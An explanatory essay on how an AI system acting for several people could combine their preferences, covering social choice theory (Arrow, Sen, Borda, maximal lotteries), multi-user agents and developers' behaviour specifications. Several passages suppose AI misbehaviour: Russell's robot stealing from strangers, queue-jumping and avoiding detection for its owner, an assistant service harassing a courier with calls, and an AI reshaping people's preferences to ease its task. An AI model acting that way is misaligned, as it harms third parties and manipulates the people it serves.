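# Combining many people's preferences in AI decisions: fairness, comparison between people, and population size

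## The problem of one AI acting for many people

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Voters do it when they elect a council, and governments do it less openly when they choose which road to build. Social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies it, is more than two hundred years old. AI researchers have taken up the subject because one AI system often acts for several people who want different things. The system's designer has to decide whose preferences count and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If the system's choices affect how many people will ever live, the designer also needs a way to compare populations of different sizes.

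*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) observes that most work on machines that learn human preferences involves one human and one machine. This setting is convenient because the two share a goal. The machine tries to find out what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it. A machine that acts for several people, called its principals, cannot match everyone's preferences perfectly because those preferences differ.

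### Why loyalty to one owner is not enough

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the problem to a wide readership in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wants engineers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and proposes three principles instead, which a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. With billions of people, the phrase "human preferences" leaves open whose preferences the machine should serve when they conflict.

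Russell concludes that even a loyal machine must give some consideration to the preferences of people other than its owner, so the simplest answer, that each machine serves its owner, is not enough. His example, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in a review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, is a woman called Harriet and her robot Robbie. If Harriet cares nothing for other people, a perfectly loyal Robbie might take money from strangers' bank accounts for her. Strict legal liability does not prevent this, because it only gives Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Even if engineers ruled out the crimes, Robbie could still cut in line at the checkout and find countless other moves that are legal but "intolerable when carried out on a large scale". People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral point behind the rules or because they are not ingenious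 enough to find the gaps. A very capable machine is ingenious enough, and if it considers only Harriet, the moral point gives it no reason to hold back.

Rohin Shah writes in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the book that giving everyone a loyal agent would also favour the people who care least about others, because their agents would have more plans to choose from. For example, if Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her agent might arrange for Ivan to be even later.

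An AI service has already caused mild harm to a third party. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes a consultant in Bengaluru who asked Faff, a personal-assistant service, to book a courier. The service made bookings on three platforms, and the delivery worker begged the customer to stop the AI calls, which came every minute and made work impossible. Poor engineering probably explains this better than ruthless loyalty to the customer, since the customer also ended up with a delayed refund and extra errands. Still, some of the harm fell on the delivery worker, who had not asked the service for anything.

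Hanson and Shah both object that Russell imagines Harriet as the only person with an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots can watch for theft and queue-jumping and act together to discourage them. Hanson infers that smart robot servants would create no more of a cheating problem than smart human servants do. Shah is less sure, and thinks the outcome depends on whether AI helps people break norms more than it helps others detect and punish violations. The objection weakens the forecast of mass queue-jumping, but mutual policing depends on norms about who may go ahead of whom, and those norms already weigh some people's interests against others'. Mutual policing also doesn't settle how a machine shared by several people should act, since it has no single owner to serve.

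The opposite design, a robot that weighs everyone's preferences equally, fails because few people would pay for it, so few companies would build it. In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Harriet comes home hungry after a day without lunch, and her robot Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. The book suggests a compromise in which Robbie keeps some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and society compensates her for any time Robbie spends on others.

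Hanson replies that any extra weight on Harriet could bring back the stealing and the queue-jumping. If Robbie counts Harriet's gains at ten times a stranger's, Robbie will take the stranger's place in the queue whenever Harriet gains more than a tenth of what the stranger loses. If Robbie counts them at twice a stranger's, Harriet must gain more than half of what the stranger loses. Partial loyalty therefore reduces the harm to third parties without removing it, and somebody has to choose how much extra weight Harriet gets.

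Critics often ask Russell, "whose values are you going to put in?" A passage from his book, printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, rejects the premise that the machine must be given one value system. Russell proposes that it learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary, and treat its predictions as uncertain. This answers the charge of imposing a programmer's morality on everyone, but it does not tell the machine what to do when two of the models conflict. Russell acknowledges that a choice affecting people with opposed preferences involves trade-offs, whether an AI system or the United Nations makes it.

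Russell leans towards adding preferences up. In the same exchange, his example of a machine that respects plural values is a simple AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. A reader's summary of the book, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, also describes the proposal as an average or linear combination of what everybody wants. Yet *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still lists social aggregation among the open research problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies a cluster of views common in the field, including the similar thesis that an AI system with several principals should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, where most of the difficulty is in deciding how to aggregate them.

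### Shared agents and shared defaults

Products already on sale raise this problem. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched a version of its model Claude that joins a team's channels on the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one Claude that interacts with everyone in it. Anyone in the channel can assign it work, and it remembers relevant information from the channel. Administrators decide which tools and data it can use and can cap each channel's spending. If two colleagues give it incompatible instructions, or the spending cap allows only one of their tasks, its next action in effect ranks their requests, even if nobody designed a rule for ranking them.

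Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, studied how well current models handle this. Developers train them on conversations in which every instruction comes from a single "user" role, so the models have no built-in way to represent several users with separate goals. The study describes the shared agent's task as choosing the action that makes

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

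as large as possible, within rules about whose orders take precedence and who may see what. Each U measures how well the action serves one user, and each w is the weight on that user. The weights come from outside the model.

In one of the study's tests, a chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates to a personal blog. The correct response follows the higher authority and the company's overall interest. Nearly all of the 26 models tested followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% on compatible requests to 86.8% on conflicting ones, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. Because the researchers fixed the order of authority in advance, these are failures to apply a known rule. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how well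 the models would trade off the wishes of colleagues of equal rank when no rule settles the conflict.

A general-purpose chatbot extends the problem to many more people, because its developer has to choose default behaviour for all its users. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers all the mainline Claude models available to the public. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, so it offers personalisation, but it also calls the defaults powerful. It collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide and used them to revise its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models. In many cases the participants agreed with the existing text, but where they disagreed with each other, someone still had to turn their answers into one guideline.

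### Three residents and one fund

Suppose Ada, who uses a wheelchair, lives in the same building as Ben and Cleo, and an AI agent spends the building's improvement fund for the three of them. The fund will pay for one project: a lift, insulation or a roof garden.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of the options, which may include how strongly they prefer each one. As in economics, it describes what someone would choose, which may differ from what would make them happy or what they ought to want. Ada ranks the lift first, then insulation, then the garden. Ben and Cleo both rank the garden first, then insulation, then the lift.

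A *utility* is a number that represents how much a person prefers an option. Utilities are *ordinal* if only their order matters, so Ada's utilities for the lift, insulation and the garden could be written equally well as 3, 2, 1 or as 100, 45, 0. They are *cardinal* if the differences between them matter too. In that case, the second set also shows that Ada places insulation a little less than halfway from the garden to the lift.

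Cardinal numbers can come from choices between lotteries. A *lottery* is an option whose outcome depends on chance, with known probabilities. Suppose Ada can choose between insulation for certain and a lottery that yields the lift with probability p and the garden otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when p is 0.45, and the scale runs from 0 for the garden to 100 for the lift, then insulation gets 45, because 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 0 = 45. The method is based on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who, as Russell explains, showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Russell therefore describes human objectives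 as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

The example uses these cardinal utilities throughout:

| Project | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 10 | 40 | 150 | 10 |
| Insulation | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 | 45 |
| Roof garden | 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |

The numbers contain information that a ballot would lose. Ben and Cleo have the same ranking, but Ben would give up guaranteed insulation for a gamble between the garden and the lift only if the garden's chance were above 70%. Cleo would need only a chance above 25%, because she minds the lift much less.

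An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or one ranking. Fickinger and colleagues write it as a function that takes in every person's reward and returns a single objective for the robot, such as the sum or the minimum. Almost everyone wants such a rule to satisfy the *Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank the preferred option higher. If two contractors offered the same lift at the same price and all three residents preferred the one who would finish sooner, the agent should rank that offer higher. The condition doesn't help rank the three projects, however, because in every pair, each project is preferred by at least one resident.

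Three familiar rules, all of which satisfy the Pareto condition, give three different answers:

- The *utilitarian sum* picks the option with the highest total utility, which is the lift, at 150. Compared with the garden, the lift gains Ada 100 points and costs Ben and Cleo 70 between them.
- *Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. That is insulation, which leaves nobody below 45, while the lift leaves Ben at 10 and the garden leaves Ada at 0.
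- Majority vote picks the roof garden, which beats each of the other projects by two votes to one.

Even if every resident is honest and the agent knows every number in the table, it might still not know what to build, so better methods of learning what people want would not solve this problem. For now, we assume that the numbers are comparable between people, so that a point for Ada is as large as a point for Ben. The sum and maximin rely on that assumption, but majority vote does not.

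### The decisions, in order

Whoever designs or audits the residents' agent has a series of decisions to examine, and the earlier ones limit the later ones.

1. Whose preferences count, and which of them? The building may have visitors and future tenants, and a resident may want something purely out of spite.
2. Will the agent work from rankings alone? Arrow's theorem sets limits on what any rule can then achieve.
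3. If it uses utilities, should it add them up? Harsanyi's theorem is the classic argument for a weighted sum, though the version on Russell's slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), requires that people share their beliefs about the future.
4. What could justify treating Ada's points and Ben's points as the same size?
5. How should the agent divide gains and losses when the highest total leaves someone badly off?
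6. Can a resident get a better result by exaggerating?
7. If the agent is a language model, how has its training already combined people's conflicting judgments?
8. Should the agent merge the preferences at all, or would it do better to offer different people different things?
9. Do its choices change how many people will exist? A fixed list of residents then no longer suffices, and the agent needs a way to rank populations of different sizes, or a way to act when no such ranking is satisfactory.

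## Deciding whose preferences count, and which of them

The sum, maximin and majority vote disagreed about the residents' fund although all three used the same table. Changing the table can also change the answer, even if the agent keeps the same rule. Suppose it collects preferences at a meeting on the third floor, which Ada cannot reach. With only Ben's and Cleo's numbers, the utilitarian sum is 50 for the lift, 90 for insulation and 120 for the roof garden, so the garden wins instead of the lift. Adding people can have the same effect. If the agent includes Ada and two regular visitors who would each gain 40 points from the garden and nothing from the other projects, the garden beats the lift by 200 to 150.

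People have *standing* in a decision if the agent counts their preferences or interests. Somebody has to decide who has standing, and which of their preferences to count, before any formula can combine them.

### Who has standing

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out the questions facing a designer who trains a model on conflicting human judgments:

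- What are the options? People might compare a few written responses, all possible responses, or the probabilities with which the model gives each one.
- Who provides the feedback?
- What form does it take: comparisons, ratings or free comments?
- At what stage does the designer combine it, and how?
- Which properties should the combining rule have? For a chatbot, adding a near-copy of one response shouldn't make an unrelated response win.
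- What should the designer do about inconsistent or indecisive answers?
- Should everyone share one system, or should there be several?

On the second question, they start with everyone the system will affect. Asking all of them is usually impossible, so the designer might pick a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children, animals and people who do not yet exist would need others to speak for them. A later section discusses people who do not yet exist.

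A representative sample can still miss the people with the most at stake. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 40 people has about a 67% chance of including no wheelchair users (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Reserving places for particular groups fixes this, but someone has to choose the groups.

AI companies already decide whose preferences count when they recruit annotators, the people whose judgments of model outputs are used in training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare outputs, the developer fits a scoring function called a reward model to their comparisons, and the AI model then learns to produce outputs that score well. Conitzer and colleagues note that earlier projects found annotators through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, through contracting firms such as Upwork and Scale AI, or on purpose-built websites.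 People join such platforms for their own reasons, so there is little reason to expect them to be representative of the people a chatbot will affect.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and suggests low labour costs as the likely reason. The figure is old and may not describe the annotators for current models. Mishra also reports that, for GPT-4, OpenAI restricted the pool to annotators who agreed with its researchers' judgments. If so, the researchers' preferences shaped the result before any comparisons were collected, because people who disagreed with them were excluded. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group follows an implicit aggregation rule, and that the result does not represent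 society's preferences.

Written principles can replace some of the annotators' judgments, but someone has to write them. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. One employee, Amanda Askell, wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues and from several Claude models. Some developers also ask the public for input, which a later section covers.

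### How developers' rules treat outsiders

In the constitution, Claude's *principals* are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude acts on their behalf and should give weight to their instructions. It should also give weight to other people's *interests*, but not to their instructions. If Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. For example, if the residents' agent bargained with a lift contractor, it could not lie about a rival bid, but it wouldn't add the contractor's profit to the residents' total.

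Claude usually gives Anthropic the most trust, then operators, then users, though the order isn't strict. When an operator and a user genuinely conflict, Claude should lean towards the operator, unless this would mean, for example, actively harming users, keeping them from help they urgently need, or causing significant harm to third parties.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) relies more on ranking instructions by authority. It has five levels: root rules that nobody can override, then OpenAI's system-level rules, then developers, users and finally guidelines. It takes outsiders into account mainly through prohibitions, such as the root rules against contributing to direct physical harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue on their own. If a model chose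 which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be judging morality very broadly. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*).

A ban on serious harm does not account for small harms. The delivery worker in Bengaluru who got a call every minute probably suffered nothing that either company would class as serious or significant. Anthropic asks Claude to show consideration for non-principals, which might cover the calls, but does not say how much weight to give them. An auditor would therefore struggle to say when Claude had shown the worker too little consideration.

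Under the 2025 Model Spec, when instructions at the same level of authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. That makes sense when one user changes their mind, but in a channel that three residents share, it would give whoever wrote last control of the fund.

### Stated, revealed and informed preferences

Even one resident can have several different rankings. *Stated* preferences are what people say they want, *revealed* preferences are what their choices suggest, and *informed* preferences are what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly. Ben might say he wants the garden but never use the garden the building already has. He might also rank the lift last only because he wrongly believes its motor will sit behind his bedroom wall.

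The economist John Harsanyi argued in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, that utilitarians should count the informed kind, meaning the preferences people would have with full information, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. His reason was that satisfying a preference that rests on a mistake may not benefit the person who holds it. Nobody can observe these informed preferences directly, so somebody has to estimate them. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether there are any "true" values behind people's inconsistent answers, and whether a developer could "correct" those answers to remove inconvenient feedback. The motor is an easy case, since the agent can show Ben the plans and ask again. It is much harder to justify overruling Ben on the grounds that the agent thinks he would love the lift if he were wiser.

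Anthropic's constitution combines different kinds of preference. Under the constitution, Claude should attend to a person's immediate request, the goals behind it and their long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to decide matters within their own life. A user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of informed preference.

Preferences also change, and an AI system may itself change them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* warns that a system might have an incentive to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. An agent that talked Ada out of wanting a lift would raise her measured satisfaction with the garden without making the building any more accessible.

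### Spite and envy

In the same essay, Harsanyi also excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are informed. He argues that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards Ben is a reason to help him get what he wants, but it can't be a reason to help him hurt Ada for the sake of hurting her, because the same goodwill extends to Ada. Ben's other preferences still count.

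The exclusion can decide the outcome. Suppose the original table records how good each project is for each resident personally, and that Ben now also resents Ada, so that every point she gains costs him 0.4 points:

Ben's utility = Ben's own benefit − 0.4 × Ada's benefit

Envy works differently. An envious Ben doesn't mind Ada doing well as such, but minds her doing better than he does, and enjoys doing better than she does:

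Ben's utility = Ben's own benefit − 0.4 × (Ada's benefit − Ben's own benefit)

| Project | Ben, no ill will | Ben, spiteful | Ben, envious | Total, no ill will | Total, spiteful | Total, envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | −30 | −26 | 150 | 110 | 114 |
| Insulation | 45 | 27 | 45 | 135 | 117 | 135 |
| Roof garden | 60 | 60 | 84 | 120 | 120 | 144 |

In both cases the lift falls from first place to last and the garden wins. The spiteful case is especially perverse because the more Ada needs the lift, the more Ben's hostility counts. Ben's ranking is the same in all three cases, so an agent that collects only rankings can't detect or remove his ill will.

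Russell uses formulas of this kind in *Human Compatible* and points out that, once the brackets are multiplied out, envy and pride put a negative weight on the other person's wellbeing, just as malice does. He is willing to ignore a taste for other people's suffering, but argues that concern for relative status is so common, and so bound up with self-esteem, that ignoring it would mean ignoring much of what people care about. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists both evil preferences and *positional goods*, things people value because others have less of them, among the open problems.

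One objection is that a filter brings in the designer's own morality. A landlord could label tenants' anger about unequal repairs as envy and delete it. Someone who believes that criminals deserve to suffer would call that belief justice, but Harsanyi might call it malice. Motives are also hard to read. Ben would oppose the lift in the same words whether he resented Ada or feared the noise.

These are good reasons to keep the filter narrow and to publish it. Having no filter is still not neutral, since a designer who leaves the spite in has decided that Ben's resentment may deprive Ada of her lift. The case for excluding a preference is strongest when all a person gains from it is someone else's loss. It is much weaker for preferences about status or based on resentment, which often contain a complaint about unfair treatment that the agent should consider.

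### Interests and moral views

Some preferences about other people are benevolent rather than hostile. Ben might enjoy the garden most and still think that a shared fund should first make the building usable for Ada. He would then name the garden if the agent asked what would be best for him, but the lift if it asked what it ought to do. A majority vote on the first question picks the garden, while on the second the lift wins by two to one, with votes from Ben and Ada.

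Preferences about what other people should get, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called *external preferences*, also cause trouble when an agent adds up people's scores. If Ben adds his sympathy for Ada to his own score for the lift, the agent counts her need twice, once in her score and again in his. Dworkin objected to counting external preferences partly because of this double counting. Choosing to remove malice but keep sympathy therefore favours people with sympathetic neighbours.

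*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates two tasks that designers often treat as one. *Moral aggregation* weighs the considerations that bear on a choice, including one person's benefit against another's loss. *Social aggregation* combines different people's preferences or judgments. The paper's example is a moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it scores well on protecting children but badly on preserving history. Leaving it up scores badly on protecting children but well on preserving history and on public access. If an option needs at least two points in its favour to be permissible, only leaving the picture up is permissible. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

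Baum and Slavkovik argue that a company that polls its users to avoid deciding how to weigh preferences only moves the moral choice elsewhere, because someone must still decide whom to ask, how to measure the answers and which rule combines them. That seems right, though a poll can still give the company information it lacks about what people value.

RLHF makes the two tasks easy to confuse. Developers typically ask annotators which output is more helpful or less biased. The answers are judgments about how a model should treat people in general, and they provide little evidence of what the annotators want for themselves and even less of what serves the users.

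### Sen's liberal paradox

Some matters seem to belong to one person whatever the neighbours think. In the economist Amartya Sen's example, which Mishra quotes, if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them even if a majority would like yours white. In 1970 Sen proved that even a very weak version of this principle can conflict with the Pareto condition. The theorem says that no rule for choosing among options can meet three conditions:

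- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Pareto*: as before, an option that everyone ranks below another can't win.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each have a private matter, a pair of options between which their own preference decides.

Sen's example, which also fits the residents' building, used a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The agent can lend the only copy to Ben, to Cleo or to nobody. Ben, a prude, would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Cleo enjoy it. He ranks nobody first, then Ben, then Cleo. Cleo would love to see Ben made to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. She ranks Ben first, then Cleo, then nobody.

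1. Whether Ben reads the book or nobody does is Ben's business. He prefers nobody, which rules out lending it to Ben.
2. Whether Cleo reads it or nobody does is Cleo's business. She prefers to read it, which rules out lending it to nobody.
3. Both prefer Ben reading it to Cleo reading it, so the Pareto condition rules out lending it to Cleo.

That leaves no option. The conflict arises because Ben and Cleo each have preferences about what the other reads. If the agent counted only their preferences about their own reading, Cleo would get the book and Ben wouldn't have to read it. But the agent would then sometimes have to pick an option that everyone involved ranks below another. Some critics of Sen reply that Ben and Cleo could agree that Ben will read the book, since a right to decide includes a right to bargain. The agent could allow such a deal, but enforcing it would mean checking on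 Ben's private reading.

Mishra applies Sen's theorem to RLHF, where the private matter might be which stereotypes a user wants the model to avoid. Mishra concludes that no democratic process can respect the private preferences of more than one annotator, and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This goes further than Sen's proof, which shows that no rule can work for every possible set of rankings. The rankings people actually hold may not clash.

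Mishra's example doesn't produce the paradox. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. Annotator A prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist"; annotator B prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". Choosing "not fascist" satisfies all the conditions. The paradox would arise only if B ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, an odd ranking for someone Mishra describes as opposing the claim that the party is fascist.

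Designers should identify private matters before combining anyone's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block it. Averaging that person's view with millions of others would override them on something that is theirs to decide. In the building, the agent should never apply its aggregation rule to the colour of Ada's walls, but it should apply the rule to the lift, because everyone pays for it and no resident can have it alone.

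## Choosing from rankings alone

The residents' table of utilities is based on the assumption that a point for Ada is as large as a point for Ben, which nobody has justified yet. A designer who doubts this can have the agent ask residents only for rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved a theorem about the limits of this approach, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*).

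### Majority cycles

Majority vote is the obvious rule for rankings, and it works well with two options. With three, it may not produce a winner. Suppose the residents also have a spare room, which could become a gym, a library or a workshop:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Gym | Library | Workshop |
| Ben | Library | Workshop | Gym |
| Cleo | Workshop | Gym | Library |

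Ada and Cleo prefer the gym to the library, Ada and Ben prefer the library to the workshop, and Ben and Cleo prefer the workshop to the gym. This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever option the agent picks, there is another that two of the three residents prefer.

If the agent holds the votes one after another, their order decides the result, so whoever sets the order can choose which room wins. If the first vote is between the gym and the library, the gym wins but then loses to the workshop. If the first vote is between the library and the workshop, the library wins but then loses to the gym.

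Cycles seem to be rare in political elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a survey of 37 empirical studies which concluded that they are probably not widespread. It also reports simulations with 15 voters, in which the chance that some option beats every other fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. A chatbot has far more than 50 possible replies to most questions. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that preferences between language models' outputs often don't form a consistent order.

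### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form. Two of them, universal domain and the Pareto condition, also appear in Sen's liberal paradox. The other three are:

- *Social ordering*: the rule always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
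- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the rule orders two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences the rule follows whatever everyone else wants.

With at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority vote violates only social ordering, while a robot that obeys one resident and ignores the others violates only non-dictatorship.

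Independence, the least obvious condition, rules out spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2025) motivates it with an example loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Of the voters, 40% rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins if the winner is the candidate with the most first places, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Rubio is a spoiler here, because if his supporters had put Kasich first, Kasich would have won without anyone changing their mind about Kasich and Trump.

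The spare room example shows why the conditions conflict. For simplicity, we ignore ties. Independence requires the rule to rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two.

1. To avoid a cycle, the rule must overrule at least one of the three majorities in the table. Suppose it puts the gym above the workshop, which only Ada wants.
2. By independence, Ada must then win on gym against workshop every time the other two oppose her, whatever anyone thinks of the library.
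3. Now suppose Ada ranks gym, workshop, library, while Ben and Cleo put the workshop first and order the other two as they like. The rule puts the gym above the workshop, because of step 2, and the workshop above the library, because everyone does. It must therefore put the gym above the library, whatever Ben and Cleo think about that pair.
4. Similar steps extend Ada's power to every other pair, which makes her a dictator.

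In a larger population, three blocs of voters can take the residents' places. Any group of two or more people that can always get its way then contains a smaller group that also can, and repeating this step leads to a single person who always gets their way.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that meets Arrow's other four conditions produces a cycle for some set of rankings. They also prove that, for some set of rankings, the cycle includes every option, so no option ranks above it.

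### Preferences along a line

Universal domain requires the rule to handle rankings that may never occur. If the residents vote on a thermostat setting of 18, 20 or 22 degrees, each probably has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes settings less the further away they are. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority vote always gives a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

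Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the spare-room rankings don't fit on any line. With three options on a line, the middle one can't be anybody's last choice, but in the table each option is somebody's last choice. The building-fund rankings do fit, with the lift at one end, insulation in the middle and the garden at the other. The median voter is Ben or Cleo, so the garden wins.

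A designer can rely on this escape for temperatures, budgets or the length of a chatbot's replies. It is much less promising for the content of those replies, which can vary in many ways at once. Discussion before a vote may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes makes people's preferences fit a common line more closely.

### The Borda rule

Another way out is to give up independence. The *Borda rule*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it, and adds up the points. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. For the building fund:

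| Project | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Insulation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Roof garden | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The scores always form a ranking, so there are no cycles. But adding poor options can change the winner. Suppose the contractor also quotes for three worse lifts. Everyone ranks them just below the original lift, so Ada puts them above insulation, and Ben and Cleo put them last. The original lift now scores 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, the garden 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 and insulation 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The original lift wins, although nobody has changed how they rank it against the garden.

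Maskin nevertheless thinks Arrow's condition is too strict, because it stops a rule from learning anything about the strength of preferences. If somebody ranks a third option between the lift and the garden, their preference between those two is probably stronger than if they had ranked them next to each other. An observer can infer this without knowing any utilities, as long as they have no prior information that distinguishes the options. Maskin therefore lets the rule consider how many options each person places between the two, as well as which of the two they prefer. He proves that the Borda rule is the only one that meets this weaker condition along with several standard ones, such as treating all people and all options alike. His proof assumes an infinitely large electorate, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the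 result to finite ones.

The inference is reasonable on average but can be badly wrong in a particular case. The three worse lifts widen Ada's gap in points, but they aren't evidence of how much she wants a lift. In the original fund, all three residents rank insulation between the lift and the garden, so the Borda rule gives each of them a gap of two points. Their actual gaps are 100 for Ada, 50 for Ben and 20 for Cleo.

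The flaw affects AI developers too, because common methods of training on human comparisons implicitly follow a Borda-like rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) explains. A later section covers this.

### Settling for less than a full ranking

The agent has to choose one use for the spare room and doesn't need to know which comes second, so social ordering could be relaxed. Relaxing it slightly achieves little, however. Suppose the rule's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, so that A may tie with B and B with C while A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions still hold, some group of people always gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference they oppose. If all three residents belonged to that group, the agent would have to declare the lift,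 insulation and the garden tied.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, go further. Their rule, Split Cycle, finds the narrowest win in each majority cycle and discards it. The wins that remain count as defeats, and at least one option is always undefeated. Imagine a larger building with 13 residents:

- six rank gym, library, workshop;
- three rank library, workshop, gym;
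- four rank workshop, gym, library.

The gym beats the library by 10 votes to 3, the library beats the workshop by 9 to 4, and the workshop beats the gym by 7 to 6. Split Cycle discards the workshop's one-vote win, which leaves the gym as the only undefeated option. In the original building, all three wins have the same margin, so the rule discards them all and needs a tie-break.

Split Cycle also weakens independence. Its verdict on two options may no longer hold if changes in the other rankings create or strengthen a cycle containing both. Holliday and Pacuit explain that neither weakening independence nor the earlier change would be enough alone.

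### Choosing by lottery

When the three residents are in a perfect cycle, any fixed choice seems arbitrary, so the agent might choose at random. To do this systematically, write m(x, y) for the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A *maximal lottery* gives each option x a probability p(x) such that, for every option y,

the sum of p(x) × m(x, y) over all x is at least 0.

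In other words, no option beats the lottery by majority on average, and so no other lottery does either. For the three residents, let g, l and w be the probabilities of the gym, the library and the workshop. Every margin is 1 or −1, so the condition gives:

- against the gym: w − l ≥ 0;
- against the library: g − w ≥ 0;
- against the workshop: l − g ≥ 0.

So w is at least l, l is at least g, and g is at least w. All three must be equal, and each option gets a probability of 1/3.

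For the 13 residents, the same calculation gives the gym a probability of 5/13, the library 1/13 and the workshop 7/13. The workshop is the most likely result, although both Split Cycle and the Borda rule pick the gym, which has a Borda score of 16 to the library's 12 and the workshop's 11. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The gym's big win over the library therefore makes the workshop more likely to be chosen, which would be hard to explain to the ten residents who prefer the gym to the library.

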